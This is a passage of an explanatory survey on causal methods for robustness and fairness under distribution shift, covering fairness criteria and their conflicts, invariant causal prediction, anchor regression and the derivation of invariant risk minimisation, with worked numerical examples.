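# Causal approaches to robustness and fairness under distribution shift: invariant risk minimisation, its assumptions and its record

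## What do robustness and fairness require, and where do they pull apart?

Ordinary methods of training machine-learning models assume that future data will follow the same pattern as past data, which is often false. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender opens in another region, a model that worked well can start to make more mistakes, sometimes mostly about one group of people. Robustness research aims for models that keep performing well when the data change. Algorithmic fairness research aims for models whose predictions do not depend improperly on a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Causal approaches to both problems use knowledge of how the data came about to decide which relationships a model may rely on. The best known, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), trains a model on data from several settings at once.

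### A classifier that reads sex from an X-ray

Chest X-rays show how the two problems can occur together. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to identify a patient's sex from chest X-rays, which people find difficult. The networks did so almost perfectly on two large public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The researchers then trained networks to diagnose pneumonia on data skewed so that sex perfectly predicted the disease, and tested them on patients among whom the two were unrelated. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. On CheXpert, the network trained on skewed data scored 0.63, compared with 0.82 for one trained on unskewed data. On MIMIC-CXR the scores were 0.53 and 0.78.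 The networks trained on skewed data had largely learned to detect sex.

Jabbour and colleagues chose a perfect match between sex and disease as an extreme illustration. No real hospital has one, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice. But Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, found on the same task that a weaker link is enough to cause problems.

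Some vocabulary makes the failure easier to describe. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a country, a year or a group of patients, whose data follow one probability distribution (some authors say "domain"). Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model meets in use, and data from a distribution other than the training one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model f with the lowest average loss on the pooled training examples,

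(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) lies from the true label yᵢ. Any feature that helps in the training data lowers this average, and in the skewed X-ray collections sex helped a great deal.

The link between sex and pneumonia in those collections is a spurious correlation, meaning an association with the label that we should not expect to hold in new environments. Many correlations are not spurious. Jabbour and colleagues point out, for example, that older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that detects signs of age may be more accurate everywhere. Data from a single hospital cannot show whether a correlation is spurious, because that depends on whether it holds in other environments.

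Robustness to distribution shift can mean that a model's expected loss stays below some bound in every environment of a stated family. A stronger definition, known as risk invariance, requires the expected loss to be the same in all of them. Risk invariance alone does not make a model useful, because a model that gives every patient the same score satisfies it as long as the overall rate of disease stays fixed. The goal is to find the most accurate model among those that are risk invariant. Adversarial robustness, which means withstanding tiny changes that an attacker makes to a single input, is a different property.

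### Causes, parents and interventions

To explain why sex is the wrong thing to rely on, we need a way to write down how the data arise. A structural causal model does this with one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes, called its causal parents, and a noise term. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) stress in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that these equations describe not only a probability distribution but also how the system behaves under an intervention, when somebody sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. In their example, the number of storks may help to predict the human birth rate, but releasing more storks will not raise it.

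A graph can summarise the equations, with an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps to produce. In Makar and D'Amour's graph for the X-ray case, Y is pneumonia, A is sex and X is the image. One arrow runs from Y to X, because the disease leaves marks on the film, and another from A to X, because male and female bodies look different on it. Y and A have no arrow between them, only a dashed two-headed line, which stands for some unobserved influence that makes them correlated, such as the way a hospital collected its data. Curing the pneumonia would change the image but not the patient's sex. Moving the classifier to another hospital may change the correlation between Y and A while both arrows into X stay the same. A network that has learned to detect sex goes wrong under this shift.

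Predicting Y from X in this graph is an anti-causal task, meaning that the label produces the inputs and the model must infer a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues consider such tasks ubiquitous in machine learning. In handwritten digit recognition, for instance, the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. In a causal task, the inputs produce the label, as when a model predicts heart disease from a person's exposure to environmental risks. Both terms describe how the world generates the data, not the method of prediction. The same fairness rule can have quite different consequences in the two kinds of task.

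### Three fairness criteria, and why they clash

Most statistical fairness criteria in use belong to one of three families. Here R is the model's score or decision, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given".

- Independence, or demographic parity: R ⊥ A. Predictions have the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, or equalised odds: R ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the same true label, predictions have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.
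- Sufficiency, or calibration by group: Y ⊥ A | R. A given score implies the same probability of the outcome in every group.

The criteria conflict when the groups differ in their base rate, the share of people whose true label is positive, even though each seems like something a fair classifier should satisfy. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both. The test satisfies separation because these two rates are the same in each group.

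| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged (80% of the ill) | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy and flagged (20% of the healthy) | 100 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Share of the flagged who are ill | 80% | 50% |

A positive result is right four times in five in group 1 but only half the time in group 2, so sufficiency fails. A doctor who knows this has good reason to treat the same result differently in the two groups. Independence also fails, because the test flags 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. Cutting the false positive rate in group 2 to 5% would leave 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so a positive result would be right four times in five there too. But healthy people in group 1 would then be four times as likely to get a false alarm as those in group 2, so separation would fail.

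Better modelling does not remove the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can combine calibration in each group with equal average scores for the ill and equal average scores for the healthy in only two situations: the groups have equal base rates, or prediction is perfect. The reason fits in a few lines. Call a group's base rate p. Calibration implies that the average score in the group equals p. Suppose the ill score m₁ on average and the healthy m₀, the same in both groups. Then

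p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, and so p·(1 − m₁) = (1 − p)·m₀.

If m₁ is below 1, this equation gives p/(1 − p) = m₀/(1 − m₁). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If m₁ is 1, then m₀ must be 0 and prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score can nearly meet the three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

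The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that its errors fell unevenly on black and white defendants, while defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated for both, and both sides could be right. Because the theorem concerns a single score, it does not rule out calibrating the score while equalising the error rates of the classifications that go with it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way to do this for COMPAS. This is useful to anyone who sees the score, but for someone who sees only the classification, the same flag still means different things in different groups, as in the table above.

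### Three tensions that are easy to confuse

Writers on these subjects often use "the trade-off" between fairness, robustness and accuracy to mean any of at least three separate conflicts, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Robustness can reduce accuracy on the training distribution. A network that ignores sex gives up a feature that works in the training hospital, so it will usually score lower there. Fairness can reduce accuracy too. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which criteria the best possible predictor meets under six kinds of difference between groups. If the predictor has access to the protected attribute, it satisfies sufficiency in all six. It satisfies separation in only one, where the groups differ in their base rate but the disease produces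 the same distribution of inputs in both, and then only if it does not see the attribute. Chest X-rays do not fit that case, since male and female images differ. Training for accuracy therefore tends to produce sufficiency, and developers who want separation usually have to impose it.

In practice, a model can sometimes be made fairer with little loss of performance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained thousands of chest X-ray models. Among models trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On data from the same source as the training data, several methods for removing demographic shortcuts closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

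**Fairness criteria can conflict with one another**, as the table shows, even when the data does not shift. Yang and colleagues also found this conflict in real images. Among their models for recognising X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps between groups in false positive rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The models also differed in other ways, but the correlations are in the direction the theorem would suggest.

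A fairness constraint can harm performance after a shift. Suppose pneumonia is more common among the women in the training data than among the men, and the developers impose independence, which requires the average score to be the same for both sexes. A network can meet this requirement by inferring sex from the image and lowering women's scores. In a hospital where pneumonia is equally common in both sexes, those scores will be too low. Makar and D'Amour observed this kind of reversed dependence on sex in their experiment, whereas separation aligns with robustness under the same causal graph. The conflict therefore depends on the chosen criterion and the causal structure of the task, and it may not be detectable from the training data alone.

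### The proposal that causality can ease the tensions

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) make the general case for a causal remedy in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, a position paper that argues from a review of earlier work and reports no experiment. Their central claim is that many trade-offs arise because models treat all correlations alike, whereas someone who knows the causal graph can choose which correlations to use.

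To reconcile fairness with accuracy, Binkyte and colleagues propose blocking the causal pathways from the protected attribute that people judge unfair and keeping those that carry legitimate information. One way to do this is counterfactual fairness, which compares a prediction with the one the same person would have received had the attribute been different. In their hypothetical analysis of COMPAS, a causal model might reveal that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods distorts the records behind the risk scores, and adjusting for this could make the scores both fairer and more accurate. Where fairness criteria conflict with each other, they suggest judging causal pathways instead of overall statistical dependence. This helps people choose a criterion and defend the choice, but criteria that conflict because base rates differ between groups still cannot all be met. They also argue that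 robustness can support accuracy, because relationships that stay the same across environments protect a model from overfitting to the peculiarities of one dataset.

Binkyte and colleagues concede that causal graphs are seldom available. Experts who draw them rely on their own judgement and struggle with large systems, while algorithms that infer graphs from data depend on strong assumptions and suffer from noise. They also concede that causal knowledge from one population may not carry over to another without adjustment, which is a problem for a method promoted for its ability to transfer. Some conflicts are about values, because people may think it wrong to base decisions on a causal relationship even if it is real. For these conflicts, they claim only that a causal model makes the disagreement explicit.

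The argument also has a gap, because the paper lists no trade-off or connection between fairness and robustness. It lists nine trade-offs and connections in machine learning generally and four more in foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They include fairness against accuracy and privacy, and robustness against the same two. The paper's definition of robustness covers adversarial attacks and noisy inputs as well as distribution shift, so some of its discussion of robustness concerns those other problems. The claim that causal methods reconcile fairness with performance after a shift needs support from elsewhere.

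*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) removes the conflict between robustness and fairness by definition, treating every fairness problem as a distribution-shift problem. An expert marks the unfair pathways in a causal diagram, and the fairest model is the one that would perform best on data without those pathways. Such data may be only hypothetical, and the result depends on which pathways the expert marks as unfair.

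A successor paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to evidence. It restates the trade-offs as demands for stability under different changes. Fairness requires stable predictions when the protected attribute changes, and robustness requires stable performance when the environment changes. The paper's list of trade-offs still has no separate entry for fairness and robustness together, but it includes a simulation that measures both. The simulation generates 6,000 artificial patients in three hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patient is readmitted within 30 days. Age group is the protected attribute, insurance type is an unfair proxy for it, and laboratory values are a legitimate route by which age affects the outcome. Each hospital's data also contain a measurement artefact that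 has no effect on readmission.

Adding a penalty for violating independence made a model fairer but less accurate, and no more robust on a hospital absent from its training data. A model that used only the variables allowed under the causal graph, laboratory values and hospital, was the fairest and most accurate. The most robust model, which came second on fairness, did not use the full causal graph. It learned from six simulated hospitals, with extra training examples that varied the insurance type.

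So fairness and robustness can improve together, at least in data the researchers simulated themselves. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of equations with one set of coefficients, and that they gave the causal model the true graph. The causal model was also the only one that received the hospital's identity as an input. They counted a model as fair if its predictions barely changed when the insurance type changed, so a model that never receives the insurance type is automatically fair by this measure.

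## Why would a causal relationship survive a change of environment?

Causal methods for robustness assume that each equation in a structural causal model describes a separate mechanism, and that when one mechanism changes between environments, the others stay the same. Researchers call this property autonomy or modularity. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) traces the idea to 1943 work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo.

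The equation that produces the label has the form Y = f(PA, N), where PA stands for the causal parents of Y and N is noise that is independent of them. When the parents take the value x, Y therefore has the distribution of f(x, N), which involves no other variable. As long as the equation for Y stays the same, an intervention elsewhere in the system can change how often the parents take the value x, but it does not change the distribution of Y given its parents.

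Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Suppose drivers learn how the insurer sets its prices. Some fit more safety features, which changes both their predicted and real risk. Others pick a different colour, which lowers only their predicted risk.

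Other sets of features lack this protection. An indirect cause stops being informative when somebody intervenes on the variable between it and the label. If a model leaves out one of the parents, a change in that parent can look like a change in how the label depends on the remaining features. The link between the label and one of its effects can break when something else starts to influence the effect.

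### An example with three variables

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that introduced IRM, use a small example to show what is at stake:

X₁ = noise with variance v
Y = X₁ + noise with variance v
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Training uses two environments, one with v = 10 and the other with v = 20.

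The best linear prediction from both features gives X₁ the weight 1/(v + 1) and X₂ the weight v/(v + 1). At v = 10 these are 1/11 and 10/11. The regression relies on X₂ because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y, whereas X₁ accounts for only half of Y's variance. The regression's mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for the causal predictor, which predicts that Y equals X₁. Anyone comparing the two on data from the training environment would choose the regression.

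Suppose somebody fixes X₂ at zero in a new environment. The regression then predicts X₁/11 and its error rises to about 18.3, while the causal predictor's error is still 10. If X₂ is fixed at 10 instead, the regression's error is about 101, and it grows without limit as the fixed value moves further from zero.

The regression still does better under smaller shifts. If the new environment only adds a constant c to X₂, the regression's error is 0.91 + (10c/11)², which stays below the invariant predictor's error of 10 until c reaches about 3.3. That is a sizeable shift, since the standard deviation of X₂ is about 4.6. Invariance therefore protects against large shifts at the expense of extra error under mild ones.

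Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives weights of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂, which is not the causal predictor. Comparing the environments helps to identify that predictor, because the regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both, whereas the weight on X₂ in the regression on both features rises from 0.91 to 0.95. Invariance methods rely on detecting this kind of difference, which can be quite small.

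### The worst-case guarantee and its conditions

The insurance has a precise form. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state it for linear models: the causal coefficients are the b that solves

min over b of max over F of E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²],

where F ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features can produce. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a version that does not mention causes. Take any set S of features for which the distribution of Y given S is the same in every environment. The best prediction from S then minimises the worst-case error over all distributions that share this conditional distribution.

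In any environment, we can replace the features outside S with noise unrelated to anything else. The predictor based on S doesn't use those features, so its error stays the same. The replaced features now carry no information about Y, so no other predictor can do better in the altered environment. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case error at least as large as that of the predictor based on S. In the example, fixing X₂ at zero likewise removed its information about Y.

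This claim concerns only the worst case. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) points out that the invariant predictor might not be the best one in the environment where a model is used next.

The guarantee also requires that the mechanism producing the label stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this a little by letting the variance of the label's noise change within a finite range, since that alters the error but not the best prediction. Training data can show whether a relationship held across the training environments, but not whether it will hold in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe no nontrivial guarantee is possible without this type of assumption.

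The interventions must act only on the features. Rothenhäusler and colleagues worked through a case in which a hidden cause of the label shifts instead. In that case the causal coefficient did worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift, so predicting from causes does not protect against every kind of change.

All the parents must also be observed. When a hidden variable influences both a feature and the label, the distribution of the label given the features can change even if the label's equation stays the same. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, showed that the causal function can still be the minimax choice in some such cases, but ordinary regression on the parents no longer finds it. They also point out that if an intervention pushes the features outside the range of the training data, the causal relationship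 may still hold while the model's estimate of it is wrong, because there was no training data there. Estimating the function in that region requires a strong assumption about its shape, for instance that it continues in a straight line.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be useless. In the chest X-ray graph, pneumonia has no observed parents, only an effect, the image. A predictor based on the parents would ignore the image and give every patient the same score. That is the best worst-case choice if interventions can change the image in any way, but hospitals do not alter images arbitrarily. Anti-causal tasks, where we predict a cause from its effect, need a narrower assumption about what can change.

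### Finding the causes by testing for invariance

Usually nobody knows which features are the label's parents. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP), which uses invariance to look for them. If the parents have the same relationship with the label in every environment, a set of features whose relationship with the label varies cannot be the full set of parents. The user supplies data grouped by environment but does not need to know what makes the environments different. In the linear case, the method works as follows.

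1. Take every subset S of the features, including the empty set, and regress Y on S.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in every environment. A faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.
3. Discard every subset that fails at significance level α.
4. Return only the features that belong to all the remaining subsets.

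If S* is the true set of parents and Ŝ is the output, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The true set passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection of all the sets that pass contains only variables from the true set.

A variant of the three-variable example shows why the last step matters. The variance of Y's noise is now 10 in both environments, and only the variance of X₁ differs. Given enough data, the empty set fails because Y's variance changes, and {X₂} fails because its coefficient changes. Both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, since neither the equation for Y nor the one for X₂ has changed. A model that used both features would look invariant but would fail if somebody intervened on X₂. The intersection of the two passing sets is {X₁}, which is correct.

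Because ICP is so cautious, it often identifies few of the parents or none. With a single environment, the empty set passes and the output is empty. The output can also be empty if the environments are too similar, or if two sets with no feature in common both pass. Peters and colleagues proved that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, the method can identify all the parents if each feature has been the sole target of an intervention in at least one environment. This condition is hard to meet outside a laboratory. They also applied ICP to data on 4,739 American school pupils, split into two environments by whether the pupils lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of 13 attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only two attributes, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree, had a clear effect on getting a degree.

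In simulations covering 100 settings, ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below its 5% target, while every competing method's rate reached 40% or more. ICP was the best method for finding exactly the right set in only 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which exploits noise that is not normally distributed, was best in 54.

ICP also scales badly, because p features have 2ᵖ subsets. Thirteen features have 8,192, and thirty have more than a billion. For an experiment on yeast with 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues had to use another algorithm to pick ten candidate causes for each gene, and then tested subsets of at most three. Of the eight causal effects they reported, six agreed with held-out gene-deletion experiments, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. However, with a looser threshold for how well a model had to fit, only 9 of 21 were correct.

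Arjovsky and colleagues raised two further objections to ICP. In their original example, the variance of Y's noise differs between environments, so the residuals never match and even the true parent fails ICP's test. ICP also needs features that could plausibly be causes, and single pixels are not. IRM therefore looks for an invariant representation of the inputs instead of an invariant subset of them.

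### Paying a smaller premium

Keeping more features can reduce the loss of accuracy. Kühne and colleagues study a set of features called the stable blanket. It contains the label's parents, those of its direct effects that no intervention can reach (directly or through another effect of the label), and the other parents of those effects. They prove that the best predictor based on this set is at least as accurate as the best one based on the parents alone, in every environment that the permitted interventions can produce. So if we know that nobody will interfere with a symptom of a disease, there is no reason to discard it.

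The stable blanket can still exclude variables that would improve prediction in every environment. In one counterexample, Y is the result of a fair coin toss and X₁ is a copy of Y. Interventions can affect X₁ only by switching a small copying error on or off. Because interventions can affect X₁, the stable blanket excludes it, so the prediction is always one half and the mean squared error is 0.25. If the copying error occurs 10% of the time when switched on, a model that uses X₁ can keep its error at or below 0.09 in every environment. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) found a related problem, namely that using all the stable features is not always the most robust choice.

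Kühne and colleagues also tested the idea on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and several sensors. An opponent could interfere with two of the sensors to lower the model's average prediction. A model that used every sensor did worst when the opponent had a wide choice of interventions. A method that selected features by testing for invariance across three training environments had the lowest or joint-lowest error for all but the smallest interventions. It did not need a causal graph, which was an advantage because the graph suggested by the available documentation implied that certain readings were independent, and the data contradicted this.

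The other way to save accuracy is to insure only against shifts up to a certain size. Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, does this for linear models. It needs an anchor A, which is an observed variable that none of the others influence and that accounts for some of the differences within the training data, such as the hospital or the date. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the residual, and let P_A r be the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is a label for the environment, P_A r is the average residual in each environment. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

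E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises a model more heavily for predicting too high in some environments and too low in others. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the causal coefficients if further conditions hold, chiefly that the anchor affects the label only through the features.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that this objective equals the worst-case mean squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to √γ times as strong. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how large a shift to guard against.

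Their own example has a hidden variable H, which is pure noise, and an anchor that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

All the noise has variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Ordinary regression gives 1.67, because X also carries information about H, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. In a new environment, a fixed shift t takes the place of A. The mean squared errors follow from the equations:

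| Shift t | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2. The causal coefficient does better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

Unlike the minimax result for causal coefficients, this guarantee can hold when the anchor directly affects the label or a hidden variable. But it does not cover shifts in directions that the anchor never produced in training. Users must also choose γ without knowing how large the next shift will be. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend holding out whole levels of the anchor, such as whole days, and picking the γ that best limits the larger errors on them. This assumes that future environments will differ from past ones much as the past ones differed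 from each other. On 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, with the day as the anchor, the best γ reduced the 90th percentile of the daily error by 10% compared with ordinary regression. They chose that γ using the test data, so a user who had to choose it in advance should expect a smaller gain.

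## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

Invariant causal prediction does not suit images. A cow may stand on the left of one photograph and on the right of the next, so no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relationship with the label "cow". As Arjovsky (2019) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, it is not clear what a causal graph between pixels would be. The causal relationships hold between the things in front of the camera, so a method for images has to learn features that correspond to those things.

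Arjovsky and colleagues use the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can classify by background, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards the record of which country each photograph came from. IRM keeps the data from each country, or environment, separate and looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment.

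### What counts as an invariant predictor

IRM treats a model as two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (The term "classifier" applies here even when the task is regression.) Write Rᵉ(f) for the expected loss of a model f in environment e. The combination w∘Φ is an invariant predictor if the same w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment:

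w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every e.

With squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best classifier predicts the average label given the features. The definition is therefore equivalent to requiring that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment

for every feature value h that the environments share. For a yes-or-no label, a given feature value must imply the same probability of a positive label everywhere, which is what sufficiency requires across groups.

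In the earlier three-variable example, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the noise in X₁ and Y has variance v, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. X₁ meets this definition because the average of Y given X₁ equals X₁ in both environments, although it fails the stricter test of invariant causal prediction.

A representation that gives every input the same features also qualifies if the average label does not change between environments. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate invariant predictor:

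min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ),
subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

This is a two-level problem. To check whether a candidate Φ satisfies the constraint, we have to find the best classifier for it in each environment, which is itself an optimisation problem. We have to repeat this after each small change to Φ, and training a neural network involves a great many such changes.

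### From a constraint to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced this problem with one that ordinary training methods can handle. They began by turning the constraint into a penalty,

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

The obvious choice for D, the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment, fails on the three-variable example. For a linear classifier and squared error, the best classifier is the least-squares solution, E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY]. Let the features be X₁ and c·X₂, and let w put weight 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Training should find c = 0, which removes X₂. When v = 10, the best weights are 1/11 on X₁ and 10/(11c) on c·X₂, because the regression compensates for any shrinking of the second feature. The penalty is therefore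 about 0.83 + 0.83/c², which is 1.65 at c = 1 and 83 at c = 0.1. It grows without limit as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at exactly c = 0, so gradient descent would push c away from zero.

The matrix inverse causes the trouble. Multiplying through by E[ΦΦᵀ] removes it and gives

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²,

which is still zero only when w is optimal. In the example this equals (vc)², or 100c² when v = 10, a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

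Training can still make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the model any more invariant. For example, if we halve all the features and double w, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls to a quarter. To prevent this, we fix w and train only Φ, since Φ can absorb any rescaling. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for linear predictors the fixed classifier can be the single number 1.0, in which case the output of Φ is the prediction itself.

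With w fixed at 1.0, the penalty is, up to a constant factor, the square of the derivative of the loss with respect to w. This form makes sense for other losses too, and it gives the practical version of the method, IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1.0.

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If the loss is convex in w, a gradient of zero means that no rescaling would reduce it. Setting λ to zero gives ERM.

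### The penalty in numbers

For squared error, the gradient is 2E[Φ(Φ − Y)]. If the model's prediction Φ is X₁, then Φ − Y contains only the noise in Y, which is independent of X₁, so the gradient is zero in both environments.

Now suppose the model predicts from X₂ alone. The best coefficient is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. A compromise of 0.964 gives a gradient of

2[0.964²(2v + 1) − 0.964·2v],

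which is about +0.47 at v = 10 and −0.92 at v = 20. The coefficient is too large for the first environment and too small for the second. The squared gradients add up to about 1.06.

For a general linear prediction aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient is

2v(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + 2b².

The penalty can be zero at both values of v only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 gives the causal predictor, and a = 0 gives one that always predicts zero. The causal predictor has half the error of the other in each environment, so the loss term selects it.

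This assumes a very large λ. The causal predictor's errors add up to 30 over the two environments, compared with 1.9 for the pooled regression, so the error term strongly favours keeping some weight on X₂. At λ = 1,000, the minimum of the IRMv1 objective still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.24. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a λ of about 16,000. Sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a similar problem weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

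Finding the minimum can also be difficult. The penalty is not convex in Φ, so the result depends on where training starts. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) examined a simple problem with two binary features and found that the objective often has to get worse before it gets better on the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one. With small batches, squaring a noisy estimate of the gradient also makes the penalty too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the gradients from two independent batches.

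### What the theory guarantees

Arjovsky's thesis gives a bound on the expected loss in a new environment. Suppose the loss never exceeds C, the training loss is at most ε at every feature value, and the probability of the label given the features differs by at most δ between any two environments, including future ones. Then the expected loss in a new environment is at most ε + Cδ. Training can make ε small, but it doesn't guarantee a small δ in future environments, so IRM has to assume one.

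For linear models, Theorem 9 of the IRM paper provides such a guarantee. It assumes that

Y = γ·Z₁ + noise and X = S(Z₁, Z₂),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are hidden variables and the matrix S mixes them into the observed inputs. The noise has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ can be correlated with both in ways that change between environments, as an effect of the label would be. It must be possible to recover Z₁ from X by a linear operation. Under these assumptions, a linear representation that gives an invariant predictor across the training environments also gives one across all environments, provided that the training environments are numerous and varied enough.

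If X has d dimensions and the representation has rank r (the number of independent features it keeps), the theorem requires more than

d − r + d/r

training environments. They must also be in "linear general position", which rules out redundant environments such as two random halves of one dataset. With ten inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs at least 20 environments and one of rank 5 needs at least 8.

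Fewer environments than this can be enough. The three-variable example has d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires at least four environments, but the algebra above shows that two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues used only three environments in a simulation with 20 inputs, half of them causes and half effects. They tested eight versions, some with a hidden common cause or scrambled inputs, and IRM estimated the weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all of them.

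Arjovsky and colleagues did not prove a counterpart of the linear result for nonlinear models such as neural networks. They expected each additional environment to rule out some of the remaining solutions, as in the linear case, but could not state a suitable condition and prove that it almost always holds. Arjovsky's thesis contains a nonlinear theorem, but it assumes the condition, and he calls the result "mostly illustrative". The theorem also requires the number of environments to grow with the number of parameters, which is unworkable for a large network.

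A more encouraging theorem in the thesis concerns a yes-or-no label with a hidden cause and a hidden effect, where the effect matches the label more often in one environment than in the other. If the input is an invertible function of the cause and the effect, two environments are almost always enough to ensure that any representation giving an invariant predictor discards the effect. However, the theorem uses the full definition of invariance, which requires equal conditional expectations across environments. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, so a model can sometimes pass without being invariant.

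### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In this task, colour is a strong but unreliable clue to the label. They built each example as follows:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Choose a colour, red or green, that matches the final label, then switch it with a probability of 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

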